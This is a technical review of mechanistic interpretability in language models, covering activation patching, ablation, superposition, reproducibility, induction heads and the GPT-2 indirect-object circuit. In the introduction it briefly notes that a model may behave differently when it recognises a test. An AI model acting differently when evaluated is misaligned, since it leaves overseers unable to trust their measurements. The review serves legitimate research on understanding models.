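# Mechanistic interpretability findings in language models: which results reproduce and what engineers can do with them

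## What a mechanistic finding is and what it means to reproduce one

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the parts inside it that compute that behaviour. In language models, the networks behind chat assistants, the behaviour studied is usually narrow, such as completing a sentence with the right city or continuing a repeated phrase. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the model's numerical weights. A mechanistic finding is a claim about what some part of the trained network does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard for the field as a whole. It defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

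Mechanistic interpretability has several roots. In the 2010s researchers inspected single units of image and text networks and found some that tracked edges, quotation marks or brackets. Others trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as part of speech from a model's internal numbers. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues made the study of such units a research programme called "Circuits". *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treated single neurons as intermediaries between a prompt such as "The nurse said that" and the gender of the continuation. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the name "mechanistic interpretability" set this work apart from methods that explained a model from its inputs and outputs alone. Engineers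 took an interest because output tests are incomplete. Two models with identical answers on a test can run very different computations, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. According to the same survey, the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer is largely untested.

### Inside a transformer

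Most language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which reads the vector and adds to it. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream.

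Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. Without such heads the last position in "The Colosseum is in" would hold nothing about the Colosseum. An MLP, or feed-forward layer, works on one position at a time: it expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function and projects the result back. A neuron is one entry in that longer list. If aₖ stands for what the attention heads of layer k add and mₖ for what its MLP adds, the residual stream after layer n is

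hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ),

where h₀ is the token's starting vector. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Because the stream is a sum, an analyst can split it into contributions from individual parts. After the last layer the model converts the vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The numbers that any component produces on a given input are its activation.

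### Features, directions and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally. For the token "dog", Rai and colleagues give "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" as examples. Sometimes a single neuron tracks one feature, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

Researchers therefore also look for concept directions, which are vectors in activation space that can be used to read or change a concept. They read the concept by taking the dot product of the activation and the direction; a large value suggests that the concept is present. They change it by adding a multiple of the direction to the activation, then check whether the output shifts accordingly. A single neuron is the special case of a direction with only one nonzero entry. Even when a direction works, the model may also represent the concept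 elsewhere. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, which one direction can steer even though other, unidentified structures may also carry it.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Using these directions causes interference, where one active feature looks like faint activity in others. Interference does little harm if most features are absent from most inputs.

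Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition can happen. They trained tiny networks to compress 20 artificial features into five numbers and then recover them. When the features were all active at once, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five, in overlapping directions. A version without the nonlinear function at its output never stored more than five. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, though much of the work on sparse autoencoders starts from it. Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Barez and colleagues cite a result in which such neurons arose even though there were enough neurons to give every feature its own.

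### Changing an activation instead of reading it

Activation patching tests whether a model component causes a difference in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts that differ in one word, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and note the logits for "Paris" and "Rome".
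3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation, for instance the MLP output of one layer at the landmark's position, with the one saved from the Louvre run. Let the rest of the model compute as usual.
4. Compare the two logits with those from step 2.
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the outcome on a common scale. Let D be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The score of a patch is

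(D after the patch − D on the Colosseum prompt) ÷ (D on the Louvre prompt − D on the Colosseum prompt).

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the Louvre answer. In a made-up example, if D is 4 on the Louvre prompt, −4 on the Colosseum prompt and 2 after the patch, the score is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. The two landmarks' names should have the same number of tokens so that positions in the two prompts line up.

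The method is useful because both prompts are in English and both state a fact about a location. A component that handles only those shared features behaves the same way in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. The experiment can therefore find where the model deals with the landmark, but for the same reason it will miss whatever part recognises that the answer should be a place.

In ablation, the experimenter removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many texts or to its value on another input, then measures how much worse the model performs. Zero and average ablation need no second prompt, but they remove everything the component carries, including information that has nothing to do with landmarks. Zero is also not a neutral input to the later layers, so the model may fail simply because those layers receive values unlike any in training.

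The direction of a patch also determines what it tests. Copying a Louvre activation into the Colosseum run tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring "Paris" back, while copying a Colosseum activation into the Louvre run, which is one form of ablation, tests whether the original was necessary. If a later component needs two inputs at once, restoring only one does nothing, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either input is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one does nothing. Real models have this second kind of redundancy. Some attention heads do little until an experimenter ablates another head, and then they take over part of its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so a plain ablation can greatly understate what a component does.

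Reading activations gives weaker evidence than changing them. One common reading method, the logit lens, applies the model's final conversion into logits to the residual stream at an earlier layer. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 activation at the word "Tower", from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, gave "France" as the top token and "Paris" only as the third. But copying that activation into a prompt about the Colosseum changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", so the reading poorly predicted the activation's effect. A reading can also suggest an effect that doesn't exist. If a probe recovered a landmark's height from the residual stream, that would show that the height, or something correlated with it, is present there. Only an intervention could show whether the later layers use it to name the city.

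### Four senses of "reproduced"

The following sections place each of nine findings on two scales. One is for the sense in which other work has reproduced the finding, and the other is for the extent of the claim.

The narrowest sense of reproduction is a *rerun*, in which the same code gives the same numbers. Reruns often fail. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and ten by people, and found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of them. Many failures were mundane, such as missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape. In another case, an agent's report on a circuit for predicting acronyms gave a correlation of 0.66, but the replications gave 0.72, apparently because the agent had scored only a subset of the examples. The higher correlation favours the claim, but the discrepancy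 still casts doubt on the original evaluation. Even when a rerun matches, the result may depend on a lucky choice of prompts.

In a *retest*, the result has to hold up on new prompts or under another method on the same model. The choice of method can change the finding. Earlier work on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, traced factual recall to a band of early and middle MLP layers, using a variant of patching that adds random noise to the subject's tokens. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment but replaced the subject with a different one, as in the Louvre example, instead of adding noise, and the clear peak around layer 16 nearly disappeared. Across their settings, the noise method gave peaks two to five times as high as the swap did. They do not call the noise result an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model the swap gave the sharper peak, but a location that depends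 this much on how the input is corrupted partly reflects the corruption method. The evaluation of *Mechanist* (2026), an automated research system, used a stricter retest. AI systems received only the central claim of each of 16 recent papers, without the paper or its code, and had to design their own experiments.

*Transfer* means that the finding also appears in models with a different random seed (the same design and data but different starting weights), size or family. To test for it, researchers must decide what counts as the same finding. There is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in two models, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five properties that could match instead: a component's function, its position, when it forms during training,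 its relations to other components and its geometry in the weights.

Trott then tested two of these, timing and position, on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of each of four small Pythia models (14 to 410 million parameters). Timing transferred very well. The heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all seeds and sizes gave an R² of 0.95. Position varied much more. Larger models formed the heads earlier and more strongly. Trott measured where the heads attend, which does not yet prove what they do.

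The most demanding sense is *prediction*, where the finding is used to predict something nobody has measured. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" because a head copies "Nobel" one position forward and a neuron there responds to the combination. If this is the mechanism, it should not help the model complete "Nobel World Peace", because the head would copy "Nobel" to "World" instead of "Peace". A failed prediction would be stronger evidence against this account than another successful patch on the original prompt would be for it. The checks used by Bai and colleagues include a similar test of whether predictions drawn from a finding hold on new data or a new model.

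The four senses are not a ladder. A finding can transfer to a dozen models although its original code no longer runs.

### Four strengths of claim

The weakest claim is that a component matters. One well-chosen patch or ablation can support it. For example, if changing an MLP layer shrinks the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", that is evidence that the layer matters, but it doesn't establish what the layer computes.

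A stronger claim is that certain components form a circuit, a subset of parts and connections that carries out one task. The standard test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the full model's performance remains, which researchers call faithfulness. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour. Faithfulness should be reported with the circuit's size, since a circuit that contained the entire model would score perfectly. Heimersheim and Nanda would be more impressed by a circuit that keeps 80% of performance with 1% of the components than by one that keeps 90% with 10% of them.

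The next claim is that the circuit runs a particular algorithm, with each part computing a specific thing in a specific order. Faithfulness alone cannot establish this, because more than one algorithm may fit the same circuit. A better test is to change an intermediate value in the proposed algorithm. Suppose someone claims that a model first works out the landmark's country and then looks up that country's capital. Overwriting the country with Greece should then change the output from "Rome" to "Athens". If the output stays at "Rome" or turns into nonsense, the proposed algorithm is wrong, even if every component in the circuit matters.

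The strongest claim is that we understand the model. Under Sharkey and colleagues' definition, this requires successful prediction on arbitrary inputs or some practical use. Patching results hold only for the kind of prompts that produced them, so a correct account of how a model places the Louvre in Paris may be of little help with the next request it receives. A confirmed mechanism also doesn't guarantee control. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that steers one model on one task may not work in another model or setting.

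## Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence

An induction head is an attention head that continues a sequence from earlier in the same text. If a story introduces a character as "Marta Quill" and mentions "Marta" again a page later, an induction head raises the probability that "Quill" comes next. The name need not have occurred in training, because the head follows the same rule for any two tokens, predicting B after A B … A.

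The work takes two heads in different layers.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. At "Quill" it adds a mark to the residual stream that amounts to "preceded by Marta".
2. In a later layer, at the second "Marta", the induction head matches the current token against these marks. It attends mostly to "Quill" and copies that token towards the output, which raises its logit.

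Without the mark, the second "Marta" could only match the first, and copying from there would predict "Marta" again. A single-layer model therefore has no induction heads.

To find these heads, researchers run the model on a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. Random tokens rule out the possibility that the model is completing a familiar phrase. Let N be the length of the string and a(i, j) the share of its attention that a head gives to position j when it processes position i. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define the induction score as

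I = [a(N+1, 2) + a(N+2, 3) + … + a(2N−1, N)] ÷ (N − 1).

In the sequence "K R T K R T", where N is 3, the second K, at position 4, should attend to the R at position 2, and the second R, at position 5, should attend to the T at position 3. If a head gives these targets 0.9 and 0.7 of its attention, its score is (0.9 + 0.7) ÷ 2, or 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over all positions so far would score (1/4 + 1/5) ÷ 2, or 0.225. That is too high for a head that does nothing useful, so real tests use longer strings. When N is 50, the same head would score about 0.014.

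The score only measures where a head attends. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) also required an induction head to make the copied token more likely. Most of the later studies rank heads by attention alone and test their effect separately by ablation.

### The original evidence

In 2021 a team at Anthropic found induction heads in two-layer transformers without MLP layers. These models were small enough for the team to trace the mechanism through the weights. Olsson and colleagues, also at Anthropic, then studied 34 transformers throughout training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads.

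Olsson and colleagues studied in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in the prompt without any change to its weights. They measured it using the loss, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that came next. Loss usually falls over the course of a text because the model has more context to use. They compared the loss at the 50th token with the loss at the 500th and treated a bigger fall as better in-context learning.

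On this measure, the ability appeared abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed constant. Induction heads formed in the same window. When the team changed the architecture in a way that shifted this window, the heads and the ability still appeared together. The team proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. This proposal relies on a looser form of the rule, in which the earlier pair only resembles the present one, as when a model translates a text word by word.

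"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small models without MLP layers. For large models, it rates the evidence as medium and correlational, because something else that forms during the same period of training could be responsible.

Later work has reproduced the timing of induction head formation. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, followed seven Pythia models through training and found that induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000, or after about two billion tokens. This is a little earlier than in the Anthropic models and about when Trott found previous-token heads forming in Pythia models.

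### Ablations in newer models

Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, looked for induction heads in eight small open models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. The heads found scored 0.869 to 0.978, against about 0.011 for a random head. Saldaña Ulloa then set the output of each model's top induction head to zero and compared the damage on a synthetic copying task with the damage from zeroing 24 random heads. The effect was clear in OPT-125M (9.6 standard deviations from the random heads), Pythia-160M (4.3) and Pythia-410M (2.1), but weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. Removing the MLP block in the same layer did at least as much harm as removing the head. In Pythia-70M, for example, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP block and by 1.41 without the head.

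So a head with a high score does not necessarily matter much by itself. But the damage was specific. With its top head removed, Pythia-160M still predicted real words better than illegal strings of letters, by almost the same margin.

Redundancy among induction heads may explain the weak results. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) removed all the induction heads at once from three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The test sequences were harder than a plain repeat because the same few tokens recurred in several fixed orders, such as "b c a" and "c b a", so the correct token after "c" depended on the current order. Without induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance accuracy, while the largest stayed above chance but was severely impaired. Removing the same number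 of other heads at random had little or no effect. The team reports reproducing its results in four more models, including a Llama and a Gemma.

These sequences also showed that the two-step account is incomplete. Some induction heads in early layers attended equally to every earlier successor of "c", which would often lead to a wrong prediction. Others, in later layers, came to attend to the successor from the matching order. The same difference appeared in ordinary English. One passage mentioned San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then returned to the Alamo. After the next "San", a late head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early head attended about equally to both.

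Saanum and colleagues traced part of this ability to a head in layer 13 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model that attends to the previous token. When they ablated this head, an induction head in the next layer still attended mainly to successors, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the one from the right context. Previous-token heads may therefore pass on more than the identity of one token. The test covered only one pair of heads, so it doesn't establish that this holds generally.

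Bajaj and colleagues tested eight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, then repeated one word from the middle, and averaged the results over 5,000 shuffles. In five of the eight models, the most probable continuation was the word that had followed the repeated word the first time. Base Mistral favoured repeating the same word again, and the two Llama models showed little preference.

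A single repeated word is a weak cue, and even base Gemma assigned only about 7% probability to the word that had followed it the first time. Removing 100 induction heads cut this to 0.2%, but removing 100 random heads also cut it, to 0.5%. The difference was clearer in instruction-tuned Qwen, where the probability was 0.02% after removing induction heads and 0.6% after removing random ones.

Their second experiment gave the models a stronger cue by showing them lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, before having them copy a new list. The intact instruction-tuned Llama gave the correct next letter a probability of 0.98. Ablating 50 induction heads lowered this to 0.28, while ablating 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. Qwen's probability fell to 0.00 without the induction heads and was 1.00 without the random ones. At 100 heads the comparison is no longer informative,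 probably because the ablation damaged the models in general. Llama dropped to 0.12 without induction heads and 0.21 without random heads, and Qwen did worse without random heads than without induction heads.

The scores behind this ranking warrant some caution. Bajaj and colleagues report average scores across heads of 0.26 to 0.54, though attention spread evenly over their 1,000-token strings would score under 0.001. Yin and Steinhardt describe a long tail of heads with low scores, which is hard to reconcile with such high averages. The clear gap at 50 heads suggests that the ranking still identified relevant heads.

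Induction heads also form in models built in unusual ways. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared a conventional 3-billion-parameter model with two variants, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The grown variant started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated a block of layers, after which the copies trained separately. The looped variant ran one block of layers twice in each pass. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads at the end of training descended from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication. Copying had placed them at the same position within layers separated by multiples of four.

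### What counts as in-context learning

Outside interpretability research, "in-context learning" usually means few-shot learning, where the prompt gives several worked examples, such as "hot → cold" and "tall → short", and the model has to complete "big →". Literal copying cannot supply the answer if the answer does not appear in the prompt. The fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token is a different measure, because long documents repeat names and phrases, and a head that copies them directly lowers the loss on later tokens.

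Yin and Steinhardt tested both measures in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which other researchers had identified as carrying a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". Adding this representation, called a function vector, to the model's activations can make the model do the task without useful examples in the prompt.

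To find the heads that carry it, the experimenter averages each head's output over many correct prompts for a task. The next step is to shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and to run the model with and without that average in place of the head's normal output. The function-vector score is

S = f(shuffled prompt with the average inserted) − f(shuffled prompt),

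where f is the model's score for the correct answer. This is activation patching with an average as the source, so it measures an effect on the output, which the induction score does not.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. In most models, however, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector score. An experimenter who removes heads in order of induction score will therefore soon remove some that also encode the task.

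When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks fell more than when they removed random heads. But when they spared the induction heads that were also top function-vector heads, the damage in models above one billion parameters was about the same as for random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The gap between the two groups' effects grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model they mattered about equally.

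The loss measure gave the opposite ranking. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the fall in loss more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues and Yin and Steinhardt can both be right, but a conclusion based on one measure can't be assumed to hold for the other.

The comparison spared the overlapping heads both when testing induction heads and when testing function-vector heads, and only the function-vector heads remained important. This is good evidence that induction is not the main mechanism of few-shot learning in the larger trained models. However, sparing the overlapping heads leaves out what may be the most interesting cases, since the test can't show which job helps when a head does both. It also leaves open whether induction heads are needed earlier in training.

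In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, while Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the other direction. They suspect that induction is a stepping stone to the function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may perform both functions, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. If so, function-vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, but the ablations are evidence against this. However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Removing induction heads during training would test the stepping-stone idea more directly.

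Kapl and colleagues applied the same ablations to their conventional, grown and looped models. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads did more to reduce the fall in loss over the text. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the conventional model did on both measures. So the split holds in new models, but how much a model relies on each type of head depends on how developers build it.

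Few-shot tasks also differ in how much copying they need. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B ten examples and had it distinguish strings such as "XHXH" from strings without a pattern. Removing one induction head had little effect, but removing three or more cut recall on the patterned strings by 75 to 77%. Part of this drop was general damage, because the model also began to produce broken output, but a large effect is expected when the task is to notice repetition. The letter lists of Bajaj and colleagues are a similar case, because they are presented as a few-shot task but essentially require copying.

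The result is also a reason not to remove induction heads to stop a model from repeating itself. Doan and colleagues found a less damaging option in "repetition neurons", which become more active once a text starts to repeat. Switching off those in the middle layers reduced repetition and lowered few-shot recall only slightly, but switching off those in the last layers cut recall by up to 60%.

### Training for more induction

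If induction heads drove few-shot learning, training that strengthens them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, using models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Into the ordinary training text they mixed snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. The snippets were frequent at first and faded out by the end of training. They trained control models on ordinary text alone, with the same amount of computation.

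In the two smaller models, the snippets produced somewhat more induction heads and made them appear in earlier layers, but few-shot results stayed about the same. At one billion parameters, the control was clearly better on tasks like giving the opposite of a word. The control also predicted ordinary text better at every size.

The comparison at one billion parameters could not show what more induction would do, because training on copying snippets failed to produce more of it. The control model had higher induction peaks, and 12 of its heads showed induction activity, compared with six in the model trained on the snippets. The snippets also displaced ordinary text, which may account for some of the loss. The evidence that more induction activity fails to improve few-shot learning therefore comes mainly from the two smaller sizes.

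Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, or as many random heads, and measured the relative change in few-shot accuracy:

| Model size | Training text | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | ordinary | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.13 billion | with copying snippets | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | ordinary | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 0.5 billion | with copying snippets | −10.3% | +3.8% |
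| 1 billion | ordinary | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| 1 billion | with copying snippets | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained on ordinary text depended more on their induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets created redundant heads that could replace one another. Removing random heads from the smallest model produced a gain of 17%, which shows how noisy that model is. Sabry and Belz chose heads by induction score, so some of the damage may come from removing heads that also carry function vectors.

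### Verdict

Induction heads reproduce about as well as anything in the field, in both the retest and transfer senses. Different groups have found them in models from 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Removing enough of them usually destroys copying, while removing the same number of random heads does much less. They also form part of the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to name an indirect object. The two-step algorithm is well established in tiny models but is an incomplete description of larger ones, where some heads also select by context. Induction explains only part of in-context learning. It accounts for copying and for much of the improved prediction late in a text, but not for most of few-shot learning in the larger models tested. An engineer can use the induction score to check when a model in training has learned to copy from its context, but not to estimate how well it will learn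 a new task from examples.

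## The circuit that names the indirect object in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as most readers would. John is the subject of the last clause and Mary is its indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to identify all the attention heads behind this behaviour.

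The prompts came from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. The main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the correct name ("Mary") minus the logit of the subject's name ("John"). It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

### The heads and the order in which they act

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. They attributed this to 26 heads in seven classes, listed here roughly in the order they act.

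| Class | Heads | Token where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | Mark this position as preceded by "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | "to" | Read the signal at the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
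| Name mover | 3 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | Do much of the name movers' work if an experimenter ablates them |

By the rule in the previous section, an induction head at the second "John" should promote "went", the word that followed the first "John". In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads instead use the induction head's output as a pointer to where "John" occurred before. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the model turns that output into a pointer. They guessed that the negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

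### How path patching found them

Ordinary activation patching doesn't distinguish a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through later heads, because every later component receives the change. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate the direct route from one head, the sender, to a chosen receiver.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". Save the activations from both runs.
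2. Run the original prompt again. Give the sender its output from the three-name prompt and hold every other head at its original output. Let the MLP layers recompute.
3. Record the input that reaches the receiver in this run.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, insert the recorded input at the receiver and let everything after it compute as usual.
5. Measure the logit difference. A large fall means that the route from sender to receiver matters.

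The team started from the output and worked backwards. With the final residual stream as the receiver, patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching two others raised it. The first three, the name movers, gave "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average. To test whether they copy names in general, the team calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two heads with the opposite effect, the negative name movers, lowered the logit of whichever name they attended to.

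The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary". Where a head attends depends on a query, a vector computed at the current position, and on a key at each earlier position. Patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads, called the S-inhibition heads. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John". Repeating the procedure identified the duplicate-token and induction heads, and repeating it again identified the previous-token heads.

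Wang and colleagues also asked what the S-inhibition heads pass on. It could be the name to avoid, the position to avoid or both. They patched in outputs from prompts that reversed one signal and kept the other. Let P be 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and let T be the same for the name, with 0 for an unrelated name. The logit difference was then roughly

2.31 × P + 0.99 × T.

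Position affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the name does. Reversing only the position lowered the difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model on average preferred "John". Reversing only the name lowered it to 1.77.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Three criteria are needed to judge the circuit as a whole. The first is faithfulness, the share of performance that the circuit keeps on its own. A common formula, which Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, use to retest this circuit, is

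F = (s(circuit) − s(ablated)) ÷ (s(full model) − s(ablated)),

where s is the average logit difference and "ablated" means the model with no circuit left intact. Wang and colleagues did not subtract this baseline. Their circuit had a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it scored 3.10, and 3.10 ÷ 3.56 is 87%. Suppose that the ablated model still favoured the right name by 0.5. Then F would be 2.60 ÷ 3.06, or 85%. If it favoured the wrong name by 0.5, F would be 3.60 ÷ 4.06, or 89%.

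Wang and colleagues measured the 87% by ablating only attention heads and leaving all the MLP layers running. When they ablated every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. So the 26 heads are enough only in combination with MLP layers that nobody had explained.

Faithfulness also can't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses. A 13-head version without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Completeness, a stricter criterion, requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike even after researchers remove the same heads from both. The 26-head circuit met this criterion when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but not when they searched for the sets that would make the two differ most. For some of those sets, the two logit differences were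 up to 3.09 apart, a gap almost as large as the intact model's logit difference.

Minimality requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary heads. Each head should affect the logit difference once some set of other heads is removed. All 26 passed, though the least important ones changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

### The score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit with small changes to the method. Wang and colleagues had replaced each head's output with its average over three-name prompts. Replacing it with the output from a single three-name prompt (resample ablation) lowered the score, as did ablating heads at every token position instead of sparing the positions that the circuit specifies. Cutting individual connections between components instead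 of whole heads raised the score. When Miller and colleagues cut connections and spared the specified positions, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. They found this worrying because this test best matches the original hypothesis.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 85%, but averaging the two ratios, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues found that scores on individual prompts varied widely around the average, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

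Their explanation is that the ablation helps define the task. Replacing activations with their averages over three-name prompts preserves the information that a name should come next, so a circuit can score well without computing that. Zero ablation removes this information, so the circuit has to supply it. Both choices are valid, but they test the circuit on different tasks.

Zhang and colleagues retested the same circuit and found that its score depended on the ablation method. F was 0.956 with average values, 0.906 with replacement values learned to keep the output close to the full model's, and 0.644 with resample ablation.

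### The model's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. With average values, the circuit's answer matched the model's on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. There were only two names to choose from, so the circuit gave the correct answer on the other 85% of the model's errors.

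Zhang and colleagues still found a gap in agreement when they compared the model's errors with correct answers that were equally close, so the gap does not exist just because errors are mostly close calls that any small disturbance could flip. They then added 63 combinations of head and token position to the circuit. On new prompts, this raised agreement on errors from 14% to 75% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of similar structure reached a median of 29% on errors.

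Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence, which helps explain where the errors come from. In a prompt with "gave a bone to", for example, Zhang and colleagues replaced the information from "bone" with that from "snack". Such substitutions restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced. Most of those corrections disappeared when the team held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, so the object word had influenced the model's answer largely through these heads.

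This result counts against the 26-head circuit as a full account of the behaviour, but it supports the roles that Wang and colleagues gave to the main heads. When Zhang and colleagues inserted only the altered S-inhibition signal into the name movers' queries, the original circuit produced the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. The connection between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers therefore also explains cases that Wang and colleagues had not analysed.

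### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by accident. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads made up for most of the lost contribution. Researchers call this backup effect, mentioned in the first section, self-repair. Anyone relying on that ablation alone would have dismissed the three heads that contribute most directly to the right answer.

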